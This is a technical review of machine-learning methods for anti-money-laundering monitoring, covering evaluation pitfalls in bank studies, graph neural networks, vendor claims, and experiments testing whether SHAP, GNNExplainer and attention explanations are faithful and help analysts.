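The 2019 random forest flagged about 0.2% of licit transactions. If illicit payments were 0.1% of the total, as in the worked example at the start, the same error rates would also lower its precision from 0.956 to about 0.24. Even that is optimistic, because researchers tested the model only on transactions that Elliptic could label, and the 77% without a label presumably include the harder cases.

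The newer Elliptic dataset in *The Shape of Money Laundering* (2024) labels small groups of connected payments as suspicious or licit, instead of labelling single transactions by their sender. This is closer to a bank analyst's task, since a payment from A to D matters only in connection with the payments around it. But the network has 49 million nodes, each a cluster of addresses, and a single bank would never see that much of it.

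The lessons about method are more useful to a bank than the scores, because the bank can make the same mistakes in its own tests. Account totals leak future information if the bank takes them from today's database instead of reconstructing them for the date of each past alert. Random splits leak information if accounts from one mule network end up in both the training and test sets. A single yearly score can hide a collapse in performance partway through the year.

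Šafář and colleagues want no address to appear in both the training and test data, which is the right rule for measuring whether a model can find new criminals. But a bank monitors many of the same customers year after year, and their past behaviour is legitimate evidence. The bank could report one score for customers who were in the training data and another for those who were not. If a graph network beat the current system only on the first group, the bank would be paying for a model that mostly recognises people the bank has already investigated.

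## Studies on real bank data and reports from live systems

Few banks have let researchers publish results on their customers' payments. In the studies that exist, the payments are real and the researchers know what the columns mean, but the labels are weak. They mostly record what staff decided about cases that the bank's old system had flagged. None of the studies below uses convictions as labels.

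### Sorting payments at Norway's largest bank

*Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning* (Jullum, Løland and colleagues, 2020) uses the Norwegian data described in the first chapter, which come from DNB, Norway's largest bank (not the Dutch supervisor DNB). The researchers trained XGBoost on payments from April 2014 to June 2016 and tested it on payments from the following six months, a proper temporal split. They counted a payment as positive only if the bank had reported it to the authorities, and 147 of the 4,967 test payments were positive.

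The model used about 1,100 columns describing the sender and receiver, their last two months of transactions, the payment itself and the results of any earlier alerts. The researchers had no data on how money moved through the wider network, so the study provides no evidence about graph features or graph neural networks.

Jullum and colleagues do compare the model with the bank's own process. Staff had examined 2,557 of the test payments, or 51.5%, to find the 147 reports. The comparison assumes that finding 95% of the reports would have taken 95% of that work, or examining 48.9% of the payments. Staff who worked down the model's ranking would have found the same number after examining 31.5% of the payments, which is 36% fewer. To find 80% of the reports, they would have examined 51% fewer.

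These savings depend on the mix of payments in the test. The test included one unflagged payment for each one that staff had examined and dismissed, while a real bank has far more unflagged payments. If the model wrongly placed 2% of the unflagged payments above the cutoff, that would be 48 payments in this test but 20,000 in every million at the bank. Jullum and colleagues expect slightly better results in production, because most ordinary payments are easy to recognise. This may be true of the ranking, but the number of false alerts could still be much larger. The study is therefore good evidence for using a model to sort alerts, but weaker evidence for using one to raise them.

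The study compares transparent models with tree ensembles only in a remark. The team also tried an elastic net, a regression that shrinks the weights of unhelpful inputs, and a random forest. Neither was competitive with XGBoost, but the paper gives no scores for them.

### A network of five million customers and counterparties

*Finding Money Launderers Using Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (Johannessen and Jullum, 2023) returned to the same bank, using network data from February 2022 to January 2023. The graph has about five million nodes representing individual customers, companies that bank with DNB, and outside parties. About nine million links show who paid whom, how many times, and the total amount over the year. Other links connect people to companies they own, run or help direct.

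Johannessen and Jullum trained a separate message-passing network for each combination of node and link types, such as a person paying a company or an outside party paying a person. Ordinary graph networks treat all nodes and links alike. In their best version, a small extra neural network learns how to combine the resulting messages. A simpler version adds them up.

They compared these networks with an ordinary neural network, a logistic regression and GraphSAGE. The ordinary neural network and the logistic regression also had graph data, since 83 of their 94 input columns describe the customer's surroundings in the graph. However, 64 of those 83 columns came from an algorithm that turns the surroundings into numbers with no readable meaning. An analyst could not have understood why this logistic regression gave a particular result, even though its formula is simple.

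The table shows the best version of each model. The last two columns follow from the precision figures in the paper, which imply that the test set contained about 1,550 suspicious people.

| Model | AUPRC | People flagged to find 155 suspicious ones | People flagged to find half of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.108 | 543 | about 14,000 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.124 | 447 | about 13,100 |
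| GraphSAGE | 0.145 | 365 | about 10,800 |
| Johannessen and Jullum's best network | 0.180 | 304 | about 7,500 |

Fewer than 0.5% of the individuals are suspicious, so all four models are far better than chance. The best graph network finds the first 155 suspicious people while flagging 44% fewer customers than the logistic regression, which would be a large saving for a bank. But the gain depends on the network's design. With only one layer, GraphSAGE scored below the logistic regression and the version that sums the messages only matched it.

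Johannessen and Jullum also note that the simpler version did much better at the top of the list, with a precision of 84% against 67% when each model had found 1% of the suspicious people. That 1% is only 16 people. The simpler network flagged 19 customers to find them and the other flagged 24, a difference of five.

The study's results are hard to apply partly because its label is broad. A person counts as suspicious if staff investigated a case about them, even if staff then cleared them. In the bank's earlier data, staff had dismissed 1,260 of the 2,010 payments that reached this stage. If the share was similar in 2022, most of the "suspicious" people in the graph were never reported.

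Johannessen and Jullum also split people at random, with 70% for training, 30% for testing and no later test period. The payment totals cover the whole year, so they can leak later information, as the address totals did in the Bitcoin data. For example, if the bank restricted a suspect's account, the drop in activity would be a clue. Cases at the bank often involve several people, so accomplices can end up on both sides of the split. A graph network might gain more from this than a logistic regression, since it can learn to recognise the surroundings that accomplices share. The 2020 study reduced this problem by keeping only one alerted payment per case.

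Finally, the 2023 paper does not test a tree ensemble, which would fall between transparent models and graph networks. Johannessen (2026), in *Bruk av grafbasert maskinlæring til deteksjon av hvitvasking*, a talk on the study's published version, adds XGBoost to the results chart and calls graph networks promising, but prints no scores for the comparison. The lead of 0.180 to 0.108 is therefore over logistic regression, and a bank that already runs XGBoost should not expect the same gain.

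### A payment platform and a Brazilian bank

Wu and colleagues' model, GRANDE, combines attention with messages passed in both directions. They trained it on ten days of records from a large online payment platform, where experts had labelled the suspicious payments, and tested it on ten later days. GRANDE reached an F1 of 0.734, compared with 0.720 for the best of six other graph networks.

Wu and colleagues chose the best version of each network using a random tenth of the test period's data, which a bank would not have had at that point. This small data leak probably affected all the networks about equally.

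The researchers first ran the data on users and payments through decision trees, which turned them into 6,400 columns, and the graph model used these columns as its inputs. The comparison includes no tree ensemble, so it doesn't show how close trees alone would have come to the 0.734.

Wu and colleagues also ran GRANDE on two Bitcoin trust networks, in which traders rate each other, using only the number of links as inputs. On one of these, GRANDE's F1 was 0.532, against 0.434 for the best competing model. This gain of about ten points with poor inputs compares with just over one point where the inputs were rich. In tests on simulated payments, network architecture also mattered less once the model had good input columns.

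*DELATOR* (2022) describes a graph network for Inter, a Brazilian digital bank. The positive cases are clients the bank had reported to the authorities, about one for every 50,000 other clients. The network beat the other graph methods it was compared with, including two standard graph networks.

*Networked Markets, Fragmented Data* (Zheng, Ni and colleagues, 2025) uses IBM's simulated payments, divided by the country of each simulated bank, although its summary refers to 1.4 million customer transactions in seven markets. The paper is still useful because it includes a logistic regression, which the comparisons in the chapter on simulated data lacked. When the researchers trained on all the countries together, the logistic regression had an AUPRC of 0.32, a random forest 0.62 and their graph network 0.61. On those data, the whole gain over logistic regression came from using tree ensembles.

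### How past alerts teach a model the old rules

In Johannessen's example of a monitoring rule, the bank raises an alert if a private customer sends more than 50,000 kroner to a country on its list of tax havens. If a bank had only this rule, every payment it reported would be above 50,000 kroner and go to a listed country, because staff would have examined no others. A model trained on those reports could separate the reported payments from nearly all the rest by learning the rule, without learning anything new about laundering.

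Jullum and colleagues found this effect in an experiment where they removed dismissed alerts from the training data, leaving only reported payments and unflagged ones. The model's AUROC was 0.852 on the full test set but only 0.706 among alerted payments, where knowing the rules hardly helps. A model also trained on dismissed alerts reached 0.822 among alerted payments. Including dismissed alerts fixes part of the problem, but they contain no information about launderers whom no rule ever flagged.

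Their model also had 18 columns recording whether earlier payments by the same parties had led to alerts, cases or reports. The bank would have had this information at the time, so it is not leakage. But two customers who behave identically can get different scores because the old rules once flagged one of them.

The labels can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a bank has 1,000 launderers. Its rules catch 400 of them, and staff report all 400. The other 600 never set off a rule, so they are labelled clean. One model copies the rules and flags the 400 reported launderers along with 100 innocent customers. Another has learned how launderers behave and flags 800 of them, including 320 of those reported, along with 200 innocent customers. Measured against the labels, the first model has 100% recall and 80% precision, while the second has 80% recall and 32% precision. In fact, both have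 80% precision, and the second catches twice as many launderers.

| | Model that copies the rules | Model that finds the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Customers flagged | 500 | 1,000 |
| Measured precision | 80% | 32% |
| Measured recall | 100% | 80% |
| Measured F1 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| True F1 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

The second model finds twice as many launderers, but its measured score is about half that of the first.

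This bias probably affects the two gaps differently. Bank rules are mostly combinations of thresholds, and so are decision trees. A tree can reproduce the tax haven rule exactly with three tests, but a logistic regression can only approximate it, because it adds up points for the amount, the country and the type of customer. Part of any lead that tree ensembles have over transparent models on bank data could therefore come from copying the old rules more exactly.

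The bias could understate or overstate the accuracy of graph networks. If the old rules looked at one account at a time, they would have missed the link between the origin O and the destination D in the earlier scheme. If a graph network then found D through O, its correct detection would count as a false alarm. But staff at the Norwegian bank build each case around a main suspect and add related parties, so some people in the data may be labelled because of their connections, which a graph network is well suited to predicting. Its lead over the logistic regression may partly reflect how investigators put cases together. Nobody has measured either effect.

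The best remedy is for staff to examine some customers whom the new model flags and the old system did not. The DELATOR team did this at Inter, where staff analysed 50 cases, found 7 new suspicious ones and reported them. An ordinary test on past labels would have counted those 7 clients as false positives. A sample of 50 is too small for a precise rate, but 7 in 50 is far above the one in 50,000 among the bank's clients generally. Johannessen and Jullum suggest using their model similarly, to re-examine people who have a clean label and a high score.

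### Ranking alerts or replacing the rules

A bank can use a model to sort the alerts its rules raise, or let the model raise the alerts. Sorting carries less regulatory risk. Jensen and Iosifidis (2023) address both tasks in *Qualifying and raising anti-money laundering alarms with deep learning*.

*Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021), from the financial crime software company Feedzai, describes a model that sorts the alerts raised by a rule system. The model scores each alert using both ordinary columns and graph features. On data from a real bank, Feedzai reports that the model could cut false positives by 80% while still detecting more than 90% of true positives.

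Suppose the rules raise 10,000 alerts, of which 400 deserve a report, the same ratio as in the US survey cited at the start. Cutting false alerts by 80% would leave 1,920 of the 9,600, along with at least 360 of the good alerts, and raise precision from 4% to about 16%. If staff read every alert and use the model only to set the order, reports on the other good alerts, at most 40, are late. If the bank closes low-scoring alerts automatically, it never files those reports.

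When the model only ranks the alerts that the rules produce, the bank can tell a supervisor that its coverage is the same as before, because every customer the rules flag still gets a human review. A poor model wastes time but does not cause missed reports. According to the Feedzai paper, rules are also self-explanatory, which auditors often require. The analyst can still see which rule was broken, even if nobody can explain why the model ranked the alert near the top.

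A sorting model is also easier to test. Staff have reviewed every past alert, so each one has a label, though the label is only an analyst's opinion. A bank that replaces its rules has no such record for customers the rules never flagged. It also has to justify missing cases that only the old rules caught, as in the earlier example of 80 missed reports.

Much of this advantage disappears once the model closes alerts by itself. The bank then needs evidence that the closed alerts were harmless, for example from staff who regularly review a random sample of them. Johannessen and Jullum suggest choosing the threshold based on the model's place in the process, with higher recall if it acts before the first brief look at an alert and a stricter threshold if it acts before the full investigation.

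A model that only sorts the alerts that rules produce never sees a customer whom the rules miss. If a $10,000 threshold were the bank's only rule, no ranking could help with D. Sorting also limits what a graph network can add, because the rules have already excluded the cases that only the network would find. A large cut in false positives may reflect the quality of a bank's rules more than that of the model, since worse rules leave more false positives to remove.

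*Improving client risk classification with machine learning to increase anti-money laundering detection* (Reite, Karlsen and Westgaard, 2024) applies machine learning earlier, when the bank sorts its clients into risk classes. Banks usually watch high-risk clients more closely, so better classification can change which clients trigger alerts while the rules stay readable.

### HSBC and Google

HSBC let a model raise the alerts. In June 2023 Google Cloud launched an anti-money-laundering product, which it presented as an alternative to rule-based alerts. The product gives each customer a risk score based on payments, the customer's network and what the bank knows about the customer. According to the companies, HSBC found two to four times as much confirmed suspicious activity as before, with more than 60% fewer alerts.

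If HSBC had started from 1,000 alerts and 40 good ones, this would mean fewer than 400 alerts with 80 to 160 good ones. That is a precision of at least 20% to 40%, much higher than most rule systems achieve. But the claim comes from the product's vendor and its customer. It also compares the product with HSBC's previous system, so it doesn't show whether a logistic regression or a tree ensemble with the same data would have done nearly as well.

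Live results avoid part of the labelling problem. Staff examine the new system's alerts, including those on customers the rules would have missed, so a new discovery counts as a success, whereas a test on past labels would count it as an error. But "confirmed" still means confirmed by the bank's own investigators. Recall also cannot be calculated from the totals, because nobody knows how much laundering both systems missed, or how many customers the old rules would have caught and the new score did not.

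### Transformers for card payments, and why fraud is different

Payment companies already use transformers, mainly to detect fraud. In May 2025 Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, announced a model trained on tens of billions of transactions. The model turns each payment into a list of numbers, which a classifier then uses to detect suspicious sequences of payments. One target is card testing, in which criminals make many small payments with stolen card numbers to see which ones still work. Stripe said that the share of these attacks it detected at large businesses had risen from 59% to 97%. Researchers at Visa reported in November 2025 that a transformer trained on card transactions had outperformed one of the company's production models. These are the companies' own results on private data, and neither concerns money laundering.

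Fraud models are easier to train than money-laundering models because victims report fraud. A cardholder who sees a strange payment complains to the bank, often within days or weeks, which gives the bank a label for that payment. The bank can retrain the model on these labels and soon learn whether it has improved. Laundered payments usually bring no such complaint, because the sender and receiver both want them to go through.

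Suspected fraud and suspected laundering also lead to different responses. A payment company can decline a suspicious card payment in a fraction of a second, and an honest customer can try again or call the bank. According to Jullum and colleagues, a customer whom a Norwegian bank has reported for possible laundering may carry on as usual until the authorities act. A fraud model therefore has to be fast, while a laundering model has to give an analyst enough evidence to write a report.

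Card fraud and money laundering also leave different traces. Deprez and colleagues note that a card fraudster tries to take as much money as possible quickly, whereas a launderer has to process a steady stream over a long period and hides it more actively. Each laundering payment may look normal, with the pattern appearing only across many of them. A card-testing attack can consist of hundreds of similar payments within minutes, which is ideal for a model that reads sequences. In the scheme with D, however, somebody else made the most informative payments a day earlier.

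The payment transformers' training method could still be useful against laundering, because much of it needs no labels, and labels are what laundering models lack most. *LaundroGraph* (Cardoso, Saleiro and Bizarro, 2022) had already applied the idea to graph networks at Feedzai. Its network learns by predicting which customers and transactions belong together, and it outperformed the best model without a graph at this task by 12 points of AUROC. An analyst could use it to find payments that are unusual for a particular customer.

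A model that is good at predicting links may not be good at finding crime. Krzmanc, Koprivec and Škrjanc (2022) trained several kinds of model to predict links in a financial network, then tested whether they could spot planted anomalies. The graph networks were better at predicting links, but gradient boosting and an ordinary neural network were generally better at finding the anomalies. These are early results with artificial anomalies, so they don't settle the matter, but they suggest that a bank should compare a pretrained model with a tree ensemble on its own reported cases before paying for one.

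## Tests of whether explanations are true and useful

A post hoc explanation can misdescribe the model, and even a correct one may not help the analyst. Researchers have checked explanations against planted laundering patterns and timed fraud analysts working with and without explanations, with modest results in both kinds of test.

### SHAP: dividing a score among its inputs

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players here are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between an account's score and the average score. In a model with n inputs, input i receives:

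φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the average score when the inputs in S have the account's values and the others are unknown. The last bracket is the change in this average score from adding i, and the fraction in front gives equal weight to every order of adding the inputs.

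Suppose a tree ensemble gives account D a score of 62 out of 100 based on three inputs: its number of payers (three), its average incoming payment ($8,800) and the age of the account (two months). The average scores, invented for this example, are:

| Known inputs | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Payers | 10 |
| Payment size | 6 |
| Account age | 4 |
| Payers and payment size | 40 |
| Payers and account age | 18 |
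| Payment size and account age | 10 |
| All three | 62 |

With three inputs, the fraction is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S has one input and 1/3 when it has two. The shares are:

- Payers: 1/3 × (10 − 2) + 1/6 × (40 − 6) + 1/6 × (18 − 4) + 1/3 × (62 − 10) = 28
- Payment size: 1/3 × (6 − 2) + 1/6 × (40 − 10) + 1/6 × (10 − 4) + 1/3 × (62 − 18) = 22
- Account age: 1/3 × (4 − 2) + 1/6 × (18 − 10) + 1/6 × (10 − 6) + 1/3 × (62 − 40) = 10

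The shares add up to 60, the gap between D's score and the average of 2. But an analyst who sees "payers +28, payment size +22" may take these as two separate reasons. In the table, three payers alone add 8 points and the payment size alone adds 4, while together they add 38. Most of the suspicion comes from the combination, which a list of shares doesn't show.

### TreeSHAP and correlated inputs

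The direct calculation needs v(S) for every set of inputs, and the number of sets doubles with each new input. The XGBoost model of Shahbazi and colleagues had 39 inputs, which makes about 550 billion sets. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which uses the structure of the trees to avoid evaluating every set separately. When a tree tests a known input, TreeSHAP follows the account's branch. When the input is unknown, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that took each one.

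TreeSHAP avoids repeating this for every set by going down each tree once and recording what proportion of the sets of each size reaches each leaf. It then adds up the results for all the trees, which works because a feature's Shapley value for the whole model is the sum of its Shapley values for the individual trees. The running time grows with T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in any tree and D the depth. For 300 trees of depth 6, that product is about 700,000. The resulting Shapley values are exact, according to *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), whereas many other SHAP methods only approximate them.

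"Exact" here means that TreeSHAP computes the formula without error once someone has chosen how to treat unknown inputs. Of the two common versions, the path-dependent one uses the training shares in the tree, as described above, and the interventional one fills in unknown inputs with values from a reference set of accounts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two give different answers whenever inputs are correlated.

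A small tree shows how large the difference can be. It scores accounts 100 if they have at least three payers and received more than $25,000, and 0 otherwise. Of 100 training accounts, 90 have fewer than three payers and received less than $25,000. The other ten have at least three payers, and eight of them received more than $25,000. The average score is 8 and D scores 100, so there are 92 points to divide.

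| TreeSHAP version | Number of payers | Amount received |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent | 81 | 11 |
| Interventional | 45 | 47 |

An analyst using the path-dependent version would conclude that the number of payers caused the alert, while one using the interventional version would attribute it about equally to both inputs. Neither version is mistaken. The interventional version combines D's payer count with the amounts received by the other accounts, most of which are small, so it scores combinations that rarely occur. The path-dependent version treats an account with three payers as likely to have received a large sum, as in the training data.

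Monitoring models have many correlated inputs. The money mule model at the Singaporean bank OCBC, described in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, has 280, most of them counts, sums and ratios of the same payments over 7, 30, 90 and 180 days. OCBC passes only the ten inputs with the largest SHAP values for each customer to the next step. If one behaviour's SHAP value is split among four versions of the same ratio, all four might miss the top ten even if that behaviour mattered most. Across all customers, the fifteen inputs with the largest average SHAP values accounted for only about 46% of the total, so a list of ten may leave out a large part of the reason for an alert.

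### GNNExplainer: finding the payments behind a score

GNNExplainer, a method that *GNNExplainer* (2019) introduced for graph neural networks, looks for a small set of payments that is enough to reproduce the network's output. In symbols, it looks for the subgraph G_S that maximises:

MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y | G_c) − H(Y | G_S)

Y is the predicted label, and G_c is all of the payment network that the model can reach from the account. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty, and MI is mutual information, here the reduction in that uncertainty. H(Y | G_c) is fixed for a trained network, as *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2021) points out, so the task is to find the subgraph that leaves the least uncertainty about Y.

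Suppose the network gives D a probability of 0.93 using all the payments it can reach, an entropy of 0.37 bits. With only the three payments into D, the probability drops to 0.30 and the entropy rises to 0.88 bits. Adding O's three payments to the intermediaries brings the probability to 0.91 and the entropy to 0.44 bits, so GNNExplainer would select these six payments over the three. Read literally, the formula would also reward a subgraph that made the network almost certain D was innocent. Implementations usually prevent this by rewarding only certainty about the original label.

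Large neighbourhoods have too many subgraphs to test them all, since even 20 payments have about a million possible subsets. GNNExplainer instead gives each payment a number between 0 and 1, multiplies the payment's message by it, and adjusts all the numbers step by step. Penalties push the numbers towards 0 or 1 and keep the explanation small. The payments with the highest numbers form the explanation, but the search may not find the best subgraph.

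*Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) identifies a more basic problem. The search is guided only by the prediction, and a subgraph can produce the right score for the wrong reason. For example, if D also received one payment from a very busy account, the network might score D at 0.93 from that payment alone, although the payment hardly affected the score in the full network. GNNExplainer could return only that payment, and the analyst would investigate the wrong customer.

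### Why attention weights are not explanations

A network with attention layers already computes a weight for each neighbour, so showing the analyst the payments with the highest weights takes no extra computation. But a weight sets how much a neighbour counts within one layer, which can differ from how much the payment affected the final score.

An account's attention weights add up to 100%, so if messages pass only from payer to payee, an account's only payer gets the full 100%, whether that payer is a drug dealer or an employer. The weights show how payers compare with each other, not how much any of them changed the score or in which direction.

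Even a large difference between weights can have no effect. In the networks of Shahbazi and colleagues, the weight depends partly on the payment's data, such as its amount and hour, but the message contains only the payer's state. Suppose intermediaries A, B and C have identical states, and their payments to D get weights of 58%, 21% and 21% because A paid at a different hour. The weighted average of three identical states is the same whatever the weights, so deleting A's payment would not change D's new state.

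Real networks also have several layers, each with several sets of weights, and later steps can amplify or cancel what an attention layer passed on. Shahbazi and colleagues cite Jain and Wallace's 2019 paper *Attention is not Explanation* for the general argument, and they tested that argument on payments.

### Checking explanations against planted laundering rings

Shahbazi and colleagues tested explanations on simulated payments from AMLworld, which come with a list of every planted laundering ring, because nobody knows which payments an explanation should include on real bank data. They picked five illicit payments for each laundering pattern from the test period and treated the other payments in the same ring as the correct explanation. They then ranked the payments around each chosen one using GNNExplainer and, separately, attention weights, with a random choice as the baseline.

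They took as many payments from each ranking as there were in the ring. They then calculated the overlap by dividing the number of payments in both the explanation and the ring by the number in either. If a ring has ten payments and an explanation includes four of them and six others, the overlap is 4 / 16, or 25%.

For the best network, the mean overlap was 21.4% for GNNExplainer, 10.5% for attention and 1.0% for random choice. The paper's abstract compares GNNExplainer only with random choice, which makes GNNExplainer look better than it was. The table gives the overlap by pattern, in percent.

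| Pattern | Share of ring within reach | GNNExplainer | Attention | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random chain | 54 | 48.0 | 38.6 | 1.0 |
| Fan-in | 100 | 34.8 | 11.6 | 1.1 |
| Scatter-gather | 100 | 19.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Cycle | 88 | 18.3 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Fan-out | 100 | 16.7 | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| Gather-scatter | 100 | 8.1 | 12.6 | 1.3 |
| Stack (layered transfers) | 24 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 |

On scatter-gather, the pattern in the example with O and D, attention did worse than random choice. On gather-scatter, attention beat GNNExplainer, both with this network and with the other two in the study. So GNNExplainer is clearly better on average, but a bank could not rely on it for every kind of laundering.

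GNNExplainer's accuracy is also low in absolute terms. Averaged over the seven patterns, about 31% of the payments in its explanations belonged to the ring. If an analyst received ten payments, typically about seven would be irrelevant, and some of those would have been made by innocent customers.

Shahbazi and colleagues attribute the poor result for stacked patterns to limited reach, since only about a quarter of the ring lay within three steps of the chosen payment. This explanation is incomplete, because they counted only the reachable part of each ring as the right answer, and random chains got the highest score despite also having a low reachable share. Limited reach would explain the 4.1% if some of the chosen payments had no reachable ring payments and counted as zero, but the averages do not show whether that happened. The table omits an eighth pattern, bipartite transfers, for which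 none of the ring was within reach.

The sample contained only 35 of the 2,094 illicit payments in the test period, five per pattern. GNNExplainer's lead over attention was statistically significant across the 35 pairs, but results for a single pattern could easily change with another five payments.

The test also measures something slightly different from faithfulness, because a high overlap requires both that the network used the ring and that GNNExplainer found it. If the network flagged a payment because of its format and amount, a faithful explanation would mention those and overlap little with the ring. The overlap rose from 11.5% for the smallest network to 21.4% for the best one, which suggests that better networks make more use of the ring, but GNNExplainer may instead have found more of it. A more direct check would be to remove the payments in the explanation and see whether the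 score fell, but the researchers do not report one.

### Do explanations help analysts?

The best evidence on usefulness comes from card fraud. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three professional fraud analysts review payments that an online retailer's random forest was unsure about. Half of the payments were fraudulent. With the payment data alone, the analysts were right 62% of the time and took 59.5 seconds per payment. When they also saw the model's score, accuracy fell to 51%, about chance, and time fell to 44.6 seconds. Adding an explanation raised accuracy to 56.5–59.7%, depending on the method, but the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant.

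A year later, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and a more realistic design. The share of fraud matched the real rate of 15%, and analysts could pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague. The researchers also measured the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions, weighting missed fraud more heavily than blocked honest payments. Each condition had 500 payments.

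| What analysts saw | Seconds per payment | Revenue lost | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 79.2 | 9.5% | 48.6% |
| Data and score | 51.3 | 8.9% | 49.3% |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 67.3 | 9.7% | 38.4% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 65.6 | 10.0% | 40.5% |
| Data, score and LIME | 57.7 | 11.6% | 38.7% |
| Data, score and random inputs | 56.3 | 9.0% | 38.7% |
| Data, score and irrelevant inputs | 62.2 | 9.7% | 29.9% |

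TreeInterpreter is another explanation method for tree ensembles, and LIME fits a simple model to slightly altered copies of a case. Seeing the score made the analysts faster without making their decisions worse. Adding explanations slowed them down again and did not significantly improve any measure of their decisions. Explanations that listed random inputs, or irrelevant ones such as the last two digits of an IP address, did about as well as the real ones.

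The analysts nevertheless felt better informed. They were sure of their decision 36% of the time with LIME and 24% with the score alone. Asking them whether they liked the explanations would therefore have misled a bank about whether the explanations worked.

Three analysts are too few to represent the profession. They also saw the conditions in a fixed order, with the random and irrelevant explanations last, so they may have learned to ignore explanations by then. The drop in fraud caught from 49.3% to 38.4% amounts to only eight cases, because each condition had about 75 frauds.

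*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) reports an earlier experiment with more people that also found no benefit. In it, 102 students judged whether a model's positive predictions about people's incomes were correct. They were right 61% of the time with SHAP and 59% without, a difference too small to matter in practice. A second experiment, with 57 participants and data on school grades, also found no significant effect. SHAP did change what people looked at. In one case, 11 of 29 people who saw the SHAP values mentioned a pupil's absences in their reasoning, compared with 2 of 20 who did not see them. That could help an analyst who would otherwise overlook something, or mislead one if correlated inputs have distorted the SHAP value.

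The studies of anti-money-laundering staff did not measure speed or accuracy. Na, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity*, showed 24 professionals two suspicious cryptocurrency cases. For each case, participants saw a list of features and a written explanation that followed a path of expert concepts from the type of anomaly down to specific evidence. They rated the written explanation higher on trust, usefulness and clarity. But the fraud experiments show that people can prefer explanations that do not improve their decisions. The two formats also differed in several ways, so the study cannot show that the path caused the higher ratings.

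The formula that selects the path compares it with the payment's data and related news, but does not use the detector's score. Participants could therefore have found an explanation persuasive even if it did not reflect why the detector raised the alert.

SHAP can assign part of a model's score to a count of counterparties or cycles, as it can to any other input. Na and colleagues argue that SHAP cannot express a pattern such as a fan-out, because it divides the score among separate inputs, but this is true only of models without graph features.

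Three analysts used OCBC's system live for a month. Early versions showed them SHAP charts, which they found slow to interpret. The bank then had a language model turn the ten largest SHAP values into a short written summary. The analysts said this reduced the effort of a first review, but the bank reports no timings. Over the same month, analysts confirmed 89% of the new system's alerts, compared with 61% under the old rules. Most of that gain probably comes from the detection model, but analysts read a written case for suspicion before confirming alerts, which may have influenced some of their decisions.

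The written summaries can introduce further errors. OCBC tested three language models on 20 confirmed mule cases, and the best one scored 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy. Common errors included exaggerating SHAP values by as much as ten times and misreading the ratio of money in to money out. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023), which is not about fraud, people did poorly with SHAP plots when asked how a model had reached its decision. Written stories took them no longer to use than the plots, but some participants complained that a story was "postulating beyond the facts".

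The delays measured in the fraud studies may matter less in laundering reviews. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) assumes 20 minutes for a first review of an alert and about 255 alerts a day. TreeSHAP's delay of 16 seconds per alert in the 2022 fraud study would add little more than an hour a day to the whole team's work. If an explanation instead saved five minutes per alert by pointing to the right payments, the team would gain about 21 hours a day, the daily work of three or four analysts. This makes explanations more promising in laundering cases than in card fraud, but none of these studies timed laundering analysts.

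### Are a transparent model's reasons better?

A transparent model needs no separate explanation. In the logistic regression from the earlier example, D's z is −6 plus 3.00 for its three payers and 1.32 for the money it received, which gives −1.68. These terms are the model's actual calculation, so Rudin's objection that an explanation may differ from the model does not apply.

Faithful reasons can still be hard to read when inputs are correlated. Suppose a regression includes the number of payments an account received in the last 30 days, with a weight of +2.0, and the number in the last 90 days, with a weight of −1.5. For a new account with ten payments, all in the last 30 days, these inputs contribute +20 and −15, a total of +5. A model with weights of +0.5 and 0 would give this account the same total. A validator who saw the weight of −1.5 might conclude that more payments make an account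 less suspicious, although the model only uses the two inputs together to detect a recent burst of activity. With OCBC's 280 inputs, a logistic regression could have dozens of such pairs, too many for a person to follow at once.

Adding up the contributions of related inputs makes an explanation easier to read. An analyst could then see one figure for "recent incoming payments" instead of eight for different periods. This also works for a tree ensemble. In the small tree above, the two versions of TreeSHAP gave different contributions for the number of payers and the amount received, but both gave the pair a total of 92 points. The totals had to match because the tree has only two inputs. With more inputs, group totals could still differ, though probably by less. Grouping narrows the difference in readability between the two kinds of model, but the tree ensemble's explanation still depends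 on the version of SHAP that the bank chose.

A bank can also limit a regression or an additive model to ten or fifteen inputs with little overlap. Such a model is easier to read than any explanation of a large model, though the loss of accuracy is unknown.

A readable model may not improve decisions either. Weerts and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw a model's inner workings became worse at spotting its mistakes in unusual cases. A transparent model's reasons can also refer only to its input columns. The logistic regression gives the same reasons for D as for the timber merchant M, and they are correct for both. An explanation of a graph network that pointed to O would, if true, be more useful to the analyst.

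### What would support a report, a validation file or an audit

The evidence in a suspicious activity report comes from the bank's own records, so an explanation only has to show the analyst where to look. The report can be sound even if GNNExplainer was wrong about why the neural network flagged the customer. Imperfect explanations are therefore usable here, but they can still do harm, because an analyst who follows a wrong lead may clear a guilty customer.

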